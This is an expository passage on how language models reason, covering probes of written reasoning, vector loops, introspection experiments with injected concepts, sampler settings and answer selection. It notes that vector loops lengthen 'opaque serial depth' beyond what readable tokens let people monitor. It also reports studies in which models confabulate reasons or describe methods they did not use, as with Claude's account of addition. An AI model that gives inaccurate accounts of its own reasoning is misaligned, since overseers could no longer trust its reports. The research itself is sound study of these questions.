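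In one task, the models had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list, and they worked through the list in writing. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct final answer after each of the last digits.

| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen model | 51% | 51% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 51% | 94% |

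The whole list was in the prompt from the start, so a network that had silently worked out the answer could have represented it much earlier. But the probe detected the answer only when the written count was complete. Both models also scored close to chance on this task when they had to answer without writing. A probe can miss information that is present, but the low scores support the same conclusion, so the written steps very probably produced the answer.

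For questions about general knowledge and common sense, however, probes could often predict the answer fairly well from the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a finished plan.

They then cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short and made it answer directly if the probe was confident within the first five tokens. This happened in 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, but never in the counting task. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points, so for some easy questions the written reasoning makes little difference to the answer.

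Probes also found only limited information in the models about the reasoning still to come. For the smaller model, a probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell with distance, except in tasks with a very regular pattern. Probes couldn't reliably predict the total length of the reasoning either. The main exceptions were tasks where that length simply depends on the length of the input. These results fit the short planning range in ordinary text and suggest that models mostly work out their reasoning as they write it.

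How much a model's answer depends on its written steps therefore varies with the task. The steps seem essential for long counts and much less important for questions a model can nearly answer at once. Similarly, removing J-space contents from Claude harmed its maths much less when it could write out the steps. But these comparisons remove or replace most of the reasoning, so they don't establish which individual steps matter. A more specific test would change one running count from odd to even and check whether the final answer flips.

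### Looping in vectors instead of words

When a model reasons by writing text and reading it back, each token carries little information, at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. Choosing a token also discards whatever else the network had computed about the alternatives. Some designs therefore feed the network's internal vectors back in without turning them into words.

Apple's latent lookahead, the method from *Thinking into the Future* (March 2026), works like this:

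1. Before the network writes a token, it takes its final vector and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this a set number of times.
2. Training pushes the first vector to predict the next token, the second vector to predict the token after that, and so on.
3. The vectors in the group can exchange information in both directions, so a conclusion about a later token can change the prediction for the first one.
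4. The sampler then draws the next token using the first vector.

In a Sudoku, the first blank might allow either 1 or 3, while a later blank allows only 3. A model that has to fill in the first blank immediately may guess 3 and get stuck. With lookahead, the first vector can represent both options until the later blank rules out 3. In a small Sudoku, the first vector's prediction moved gradually towards a single digit over the extra steps.

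Researchers trained two-layer transformers on four puzzles and compared lookahead with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which add the same number of positions as lookahead but don't feed vectors back.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which node a path leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
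| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain on the full-sized Sudoku is large, but the gain on mazes is about six more correct answers on a test set of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

Adding ordinary layers didn't have the same effect. A 32-layer transformer got 80% on the small Sudoku, while a two-layer one with 15 loops, which needs a similar amount of computation, got 89%. A version whose vectors weren't trained to predict later tokens improved less, so part of the benefit came from that training.

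Results were much weaker for models that had already been pretrained. On grade-school maths problems, OLMo 2 1B improved from 38% to 39% at best and Qwen 2.5 0.5B from 46.3% to 47%, and Qwen didn't improve at Sudoku. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already have learned some lookahead. It may also be difficult to add a new kind of loop to a network that has learned to work without one.

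These designs change how much reasoning can happen between one readable token and the next. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure of this that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2026. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, the chain is about as long as the number of layers. Sending vectors through a two-layer network 15 times extends it from 2 layers to about 30.

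### Is language the medium of thought or a support for it?

People also talk themselves through problems, and philosophers have long disagreed about what this inner speech does. Some hold that people think in language, and others that they think by other means and use language to organise or communicate the results.

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) uses language models to argue for the first view. Rothschild says that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. His explanation is that language leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as all of *War and Peace*. Predicting what follows from a situation becomes manageable when there is so much less to keep track of.

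This explanation is reasonable, but language models might instead reason well because people have written down an enormous number of arguments, proofs and explanations, far more than video contains. That could be true even if language were no better than other media for reasoning. Rothschild also leaves open how much language shapes human thought and how much thought shapes language. Jerry Fodor and, more recently, Evelina Fedorenko and coworkers, among others, think that language contributes much less to thinking.

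Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* is closer to the second view. On this account, a language model resembles the human language faculty, which is only one part of a mind and works alongside others such as memory and imagination. Inner speech helps coordinate these parts. Buckner draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that young children's habit of talking to themselves helps them solve problems and later turns into silent inner speech. When a child ties a shoe while reciting a rhyme about rabbit ears, for example, the rhyme keeps the steps in order and the child's attention on the goal. Jean Piaget, by contrast, saw this habit as an immature form of conversation that children grow out of.

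A model's written reasoning is partly an external memory and partly something like thinking in language. In the room puzzle, a line such as "Ann 2, Ben 3, Cal 1" works mainly as a memory, and any other symbols would do as well, which is closer to Buckner's picture. But a language model has no separate faculties for its words to coordinate, and the next pass computes directly from what the last one wrote, which is closer to thinking in language.

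Vector loops could help decide between the two views. If a model that looped in vectors learned to reason across many subjects as well as models that write in words, written language would not be necessary as a medium for reasoning, though training on text might still be necessary. Latent lookahead has so far reasoned this well only on narrow puzzles.

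## Whether models have thoughts about their own states

A model's written reasoning is usually about the problem it has to solve, but it can also be about the model itself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no way to read aloud, but poets often mention doing so, which is enough to explain why it wrote this.

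### What a report has to depend on

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They think the elephant description doesn't meet this definition. Some of it may match what went on inside Gemini, since activations that represent elephants presumably played a part, but imitation of human writers explains the text much better.

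Rosenthal holds that a state becomes conscious through a higher-order thought about it. As *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* explains, related theories replace the thought with something more like perception, but they all need one representation to be about another. If a model's reports come from a representation of its own state, they should generally change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same. Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can be mistaken, so one wrong report doesn't rule out such a thought.

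Causal dependence on an earlier state isn't enough to make a later state a thought about it. Each layer of a network computes its output from an earlier one, $y = f(x)$. *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* points out that if any such transformation counted as a representation of $x$, every later layer would contain higher-order representations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels a review as negative. The label depends on the model's activations, but nobody would call this introspection.

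Singh and colleagues therefore set two conditions. One is privileged access, meaning the report uses information about the internal state that the input alone doesn't provide. The other is second-order computation, meaning the network represents something about one of its other representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned theories of consciousness into lists of properties that researchers can look for in AI systems. They drew four from higher-order theories:

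- Perception that is noisy, or that the system partly generates from its own expectations.
- Metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- A general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update beliefs according to what the monitoring finds.
- Sparse and smooth coding that produces a "quality space", in which similar experiences lie close together.

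The experiments below mostly concern monitoring and can't establish that a model is conscious. The theories also face objections. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes one, which is that it is unclear how an unconscious higher-order thought could make another state conscious.

### Reports an outsider could make

Comșa and Shanahan accept one case as a minimal example of introspection. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its temperature, which controls how random the sampler's choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it produced rambling text and no accurate answer.

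A correct report of the temperature meets their definition, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. But another reader could draw the same conclusion from the same text. According to Singh and colleagues, Song and coworkers argued in 2025 that an introspective process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Temperature is also a setting of the sampler rather than a state of the network, so the network can get information about it only from the prompt or the tokens already drawn.

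Song and coworkers also tested privileged access directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how they asked models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match another model's, but the answers matched no better.

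Another experiment seemed to show privileged access. Felix Binder and coworkers trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. But Singh and colleagues note that the first model could have done this by simulating its own response, much as someone can predict their answer to a question by answering it. This uses the model's own weights but doesn't require any thought about its states. Song and coworkers add that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself.

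### Confidence and knowledge

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A well-calibrated model should be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reviews evidence that models can do this to some extent. Saurav Kadavath and coworkers found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions are suitably formatted, and that models can be trained to predict whether they know an answer. Another group trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and its calibration carried over moderately well to different kinds of questions.

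A model can be well calibrated without inspecting its own states, because it can judge difficulty from the question itself. A question about the capital of France, for example, is easier than one about the population of a village in 1850. Singh and colleagues found something similar in a study of conflicting beliefs. They gave models false evidence about a fact, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to predict a measure of how strongly their internal states favoured one answer. A simple classifier that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. For Gemma 3-27B's learned answers, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

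*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, identified part of the mechanism that leads Claude to say "I don't know". When someone asks about a person, features that lead Claude to decline are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, so Claude answers. Lindsey notes that this mechanism seems to work separately from the retrieval of facts about the person. Claude can therefore recognise a name and answer without accurate facts about the person. People make similar mistakes when a question feels familiar and they wrongly expect to remember the answer.

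Models can also report preferences that training has just given them. Dillon Plunkett and coworkers trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different attributes, such as giving a flat's size three times as much weight as its view. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have got them from what people usually say. But Singh and colleagues mention that Plunkett's group acknowledged the model may have stored facts about itself in training rather than monitored its decisions as it made them.

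Models do much worse at explaining how they calculate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method people learn at school and describe in writing. Training had taught Claude both to add and to explain addition, but nothing required its explanation to match the method it used.

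### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state directly. The Jacobian-lens study later used this approach too. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for bread, which Lindsey added to the residual stream at one layer, at a chosen strength.

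Researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent and named the right concept, and if the model reported an injected thought before it wrote the concept's name.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", so it is not surprising that the model names the concept correctly. It is harder to explain why the model says it has detected something, since nothing about bread implies that someone has tampered with the network. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no".

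Lindsey judged the reports by four criteria. A report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than just putting the state into words. The experiment gives good evidence on the first three criteria but, as Lindsey acknowledges, only indirect evidence on the last.

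In one failure described in Lindsey's 2026 version of the paper, the injected concept was the ocean and Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected Claude's reply even though Claude denied detecting it. Success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

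### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable responses and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time.

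When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had known roughly what the injected concept was, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. In another test, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen then named the right concept much less often, but detected an injection about as often as before. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly make up what it is, much as people sometimes invent explanations for their own behaviour.

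Their control questions also show that an injection can easily produce a false report. In one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain detection in these layers. But in many other layers, it said "yes" about as often when asked whether someone had injected thoughts into another model as when asked about itself.

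Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from an unusual prompt. They added an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt but did not alter the activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart.

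This is a serious problem for the claim that these models detect injections as such. It is weaker evidence that they don't monitor themselves at all, because a system could notice an unusual internal state without knowing its cause, just as people can feel dizzy without knowing whether they are ill or the floor is moving. Lindsey's experiments include some evidence on the other side. When Lindsey injected a concept while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence, the model could repeat the sentence or name the concept, depending on the question. All the Claude models tested did this well above chance.

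### The mechanism behind detection

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They injected concepts at layer 37 and found two kinds of features in later layers:

1. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
2. "Evidence carriers", most common just after the injection, respond to particular kinds of change. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes only a little.
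3. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

Restoring the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The mechanism resembles the one for unfamiliar names in Claude, where a default response also occurs unless something suppresses it.

Post-training seems to create much of this mechanism. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses, not after the earlier training on example responses.

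The hit rates may also understate what models can detect, because many models have learned in training to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a vector trained for this task raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

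Such a mechanism might represent the network's own state or merely respond to it. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It could be very accurate without monitoring its state in any interesting sense. A new task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence against so simple an explanation. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked models to say which position had changed, or "none". Three models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random. They scored below chance when the injected change was random but the same size, so they weren't simply picking the position with the largest activation.

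Zou and colleagues found that some attention heads ("gate heads") affect whether a model reports an injected change, while others ("router heads") affect which position it names. They copied gate-head activity from a run with the change injected at one position and router-head activity from a run with it injected at another. The model usually named the position from the router heads' run. Restoring the gate heads to normal could suppress the report even when the router heads still had information about the position.

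But accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers presented the task. In one version, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. The researchers had also selected concepts on which the models did well. Still, a state that indicates both a change and its location is closer to a higher-order thought than a general alarm is. It is unclear whether the network represents the change as a change in its own state or just as an oddity at position 6.

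### A word the model didn't choose

In the test most relevant to generation and selection, Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

In a second version, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" at positions before the inserted word. Claude then called the word an accident less often. When it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

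The text up to Lindsey's question was the same in both versions. Only the stored vectors for earlier positions differed, because in one version they contained the injected concept, so they must have caused the different answer. If Claude had ignored its earlier states and inferred from the sentence alone what it would have said, it would have disowned "bread" both times.

Injecting the same vector after the inserted word, while Claude read the question, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey therefore suggests that attention compares the word in the text with the output the network had prepared before that word. The effect of injecting the vector before the word was strongest slightly past the middle layer, while the detection of injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

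A simpler possible explanation for part of this result is that the injected concept made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence, without the network representing it as something it had intended to say. An experimenter could test this by having another character in the conversation say "bread". If Claude then found the word natural but didn't claim it as its own, that would favour the explanation based on intention.

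Other evidence supports the idea that models can use their earlier states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped before the model wrote its answer. Macar and colleagues report that Qwen detected 0.3% of these injections by default, but 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how introspection might work in such a model.

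Comparing a word with an earlier state is a kind of monitoring, but it happens after the word is in the text. It can't influence the choice of that word, but it can affect what the model writes next, such as a correction. This could be useful in ordinary writing, because the sampler sometimes picks a token that the network gave a low probability.

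## From probabilities to a chosen token

How often the sampler draws an unlikely token depends on its settings. The sampler is about the simplest controller a language model could have. A basic sampler receives only one score per token, so the same scores give the same odds whatever the text is about. The chosen token can affect the network only once the software feeds it back in at the start of the next pass.

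### Temperature, top-p and beam search

The main setting is the temperature, $T$, which divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 87%, 12% and 2%. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token gets almost all the probability. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

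Other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, then rescales those probabilities to total 100%. With $p = 0.9$, the first two tokens above are enough, since they total 91%, and their probabilities become 73% and 27%. The set shrinks when one token is nearly certain and grows when many tokens are plausible.

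Unlikely tokens matter because there are many of them and their probabilities add up. If the tokens that make no sense share only 1% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will still contain about five of them. Draws like these caused 6% of the taxi network's illegal turns. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a cutoff can guarantee every remaining token has some chance of being a real continuation. For example, if a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token it gives more than 0.001 must be possible. But a cutoff can also remove rare tokens that would have been fine.

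Beam search compares longer stretches of text. It keeps, say, the five most probable partial texts, extends each with every likely next token, and keeps the five most probable results. This brings it closer to the most probable complete text. According to *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), such methods suit tasks that put many constraints on the output, such as translation.

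For open-ended writing, the most probable text is often poor. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that beam search produced bland, incoherent or repetitive text, and they introduced top-p sampling as an alternative. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but hardly any real sequence looks like that. Similarly, people regularly write words that weren't the most likely choice.

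### Choosing tokens and choosing texts

A low temperature favours probable tokens, but not necessarily probable texts. Suppose a text starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Six equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each A text then has a probability of 0.1, while the B text has a probability of 0.4.

A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A goes from 0.6 to 0.36 and B from 0.4 to 0.16, so after rescaling, the text starts with A 69% of the time. If we square the probabilities of whole texts instead, the six A texts go from 0.1 to 0.01 each, or 0.06 in total, while the B text goes from 0.4 to 0.16. After rescaling, the text starts with B 73% of the time.

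In general, raising whole-text probabilities to a power $\alpha$ gives a first token $y$ the weight

$$p(y)^\alpha \times \sum_{\text{endings } e} p(e \mid y)^\alpha$$

The first factor is what a temperature of $1/\alpha$ would give. The second depends on how the probability is spread over the possible endings, and in the example it is 1/6 for A and 1 for B. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits Ji and coworkers with this way of splitting the weight. The second factor plays much the same role as the value of the future, $V$, in the theory of exact prediction. A sampler can't calculate this factor from the next token's scores, but can estimate it by having the network write some continuations.

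### Sharpening whole texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get better reasoning from existing models by favouring probable texts in this way, without further training and without a verifier. Their procedure, which uses a standard statistical method known as Metropolis–Hastings, works like this:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
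3. The program compares the two versions and decides which to keep.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

If $x$ is the current text, $x'$ is the rewrite and $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of producing that rewrite from $x$, the program accepts the rewrite with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

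Karan and Du mostly used $\alpha = 4$. If the model rewrote at its ordinary temperature of 1, the fraction would simplify to $(p(x')/p(x))^3$. The program would always accept a more probable rewrite, and would accept one that was half as probable one time in eight. In practice the model rewrote at a temperature of 0.25, and the $q$ terms correct for this.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is the same model after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

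| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-text sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

A sampler alone can therefore come close to the results of reinforcement learning on these tests. But most of the improvement in maths came from lowering the temperature, and whole-text sharpening added another 6 points. Some of the reinforcement-learning results that sharpening beat were also weak baselines. With Phi-3.5-mini, sharpening scored 73% in programming, but reinforcement learning on maths had reduced that model's programming score from 21% to 13%.

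These results can be reconciled with the finding that the most probable text is often poor. Unlike a calculation, a story benefits from surprises. Also, Karan and Du found only that more probable solutions tended to be correct, and they caution that the most probable one isn't necessarily the best.

The procedure is expensive because each rewrite can go back to any earlier point. With $N$ rewrites per block and $B$ tokens in each block, a text of $T$ tokens requires the model to generate about

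$$\frac{N T^2}{4B}$$

tokens in total. For the average maths answer of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many as usual. An answer of 3,072 tokens would take 40 times as many. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the delay impractical and describes a faster method with similar accuracy, which cuts the time by a factor of 7 to 40.

Sharpening has also been less successful on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Sharpening raised three models' scores on MATH500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but did not consistently raise scores on AIME, a much harder maths competition. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored about 6 to 14 points higher on AIME than models using sharpening.

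### Where a text forks

Rewriting from a random position wastes effort if most positions make little difference. A follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), therefore rewrites from positions where the next token is most uncertain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. For the three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, it is about 0.83.

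In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain positions tended to produce words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", while the most certain ones mostly completed words or expressions. Lowering the temperature only at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other positions.

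A model can be unsure between "big" and "large", so high entropy doesn't show that a choice matters. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) directly measured how the choice of token affects the final answer. They took a text by GPT-3.5 and, at every token, had the model write 30 continuations from each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%. From these they calculated how likely each final answer was at that point.

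GPT-3.5 answered a film question by greedy choice, taking the most probable token at each step. The most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the model wrote "Mia" as the first name of an actress. After that, the answer was almost always Mia Sara, so greedy choice had led the model away from the most probable answer. In another text, the answer to a problem about electricity costs depended on whether "weekly consumption" was followed by an opening bracket or the word "by".

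Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such sudden change in 27% to 43% of texts on four sets of maths and knowledge questions. The figure was 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names, 7% for stories and zero for coin-flip puzzles. Less likely tokens add to the risk, because small chances of a change build up over a long text.

Some of the apparent instability was noise, however. With 30 continuations, an estimate of a true 50% share is typically off by about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used at least 200 continuations per alternative with two newer models. They found that the answer probabilities changed smoothly through most of each text, with sharp jumps at only a few points. They tested only models with 8 billion weights writing short solutions to multiple-choice questions.

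Zhang and colleagues found a different kind of evidence that a few token choices matter a great deal. They had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but used the token preferred by a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained version usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. These tokens affect the text well after them because the base model continues from each one, and its solutions became almost twice as long.

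In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks may reveal a difference between people and language models. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story will probably correct the slip, whereas a model might go on to write about a hole. This could mean that the model decides what to say as it writes, or that it had planned to write about a hotel and then adapted to the word the sampler drew.

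### Traces of the paths not taken

If a network represents the answers it could still reach, researchers might be able to read them without generating thousands of continuations. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.2 3B to predict the probability of each final answer. Their average error (KL divergence) was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes trained on the activations of Gemma-2 2B as it read the same text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its likely answers beyond what another model can extract from the text.

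The study used only ten texts. The researchers tested the probes on tokens they had not used for training, but these apparently came from the same texts. This makes the task easier, because answer probabilities usually change little from one token to the next. Gemma's higher error could also be due to its smaller size.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama towards a particular answer. In a problem about profit and loss, this often worked until the model wrote "loss", after which it almost never did. Across token positions in this one text, steering worked better where the model was already more likely to give the target answer (a moderate correlation of 0.57). This suggests that some alternatives remain available inside the network until the model writes a token that rules them out.

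A model can represent how likely an answer is without representing the steps that lead to it. Sion similarly distinguishes information about the text a model will write from information about where an unchosen action would lead. Zur's probes tested only for the likely answers, so their results don't conflict with Sion's failure to find the unchosen branch in Gemma-4.

### When the network sets the temperature

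The best sampler settings depend on the task. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that one Llama model did best with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one maths competition, but with 0.3 and 0.6 on science questions. They therefore added two small networks that use the model's final vector to choose a temperature and a top-p value for every token.

Training these networks required a change to top-p. Normally, a token outside the cutoff has a probability of exactly zero, so training gets no signal about how to move the cutoff. During training, the researchers instead multiplied each token's probability by

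$$e^{-30 \max(0,\, c - p)}$$

where $c$ is the total probability of that token and all the more likely ones. A token 0.05 beyond the cutoff keeps about 22% of its probability, so small changes to the cutoff now affect the result. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.

Learned settings, adjusted at every token, raised four models' average maths scores by 0.5 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, and generation took less than 2% longer. Greedy choice had the lowest average for every model. But the learned settings did only about as well as the best fixed settings, which the researchers found by trying many values on the test questions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding a suitable level of randomness for the task, rather than from adjusting it at every token.

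The added networks also sometimes responded to requests in the prompt for more or less varied answers. After extra training, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 and had some effect on 99 of 100 questions. Even a request for no randomness reduced the temperature only modestly.

In this design, the network controls how random the draw is, though a separate program still makes the draw. Even an ordinary network can make its text less random by producing scores that are further apart. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5.

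Some companies have stopped letting users adjust the sampler. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause repetition or worse reasoning. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the system ignores temperature, top-k and top-p settings, and suggests adjusting how much the model thinks instead. According to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the same three settings.

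## Choosing among finished answers

A sampler has to pick each token before anyone can tell where it will lead. Other controllers choose what to keep after the model has written a step or a whole answer, so their choice can depend on the content of that text. This doesn't change the model's weights.

In the simplest design, best-of-n, the model answers the same question $n$ times, a verifier scores the answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The table compares this with four other common designs.

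| Method | What the controller sees | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Complete answers and a score for each | After the model has written all $n$ answers |
| Majority vote | Only the final result of each answer | After the model has written all $n$ answers |
| Step scoring | The solution so far | After each step |
| Tree search | Several unfinished solutions and an estimate of how promising each one is | After each step, with the option of returning to an earlier branch |
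| Propose, check and revise | One complete draft and the problems a checker found in it | After each draft, when the problems become part of the next prompt |

### What extra tries can add

If each try is right with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ tries is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, ten tries include at least one right answer 89% of the time. With $p = 0.01$, they do so only about 10% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 230 tries.

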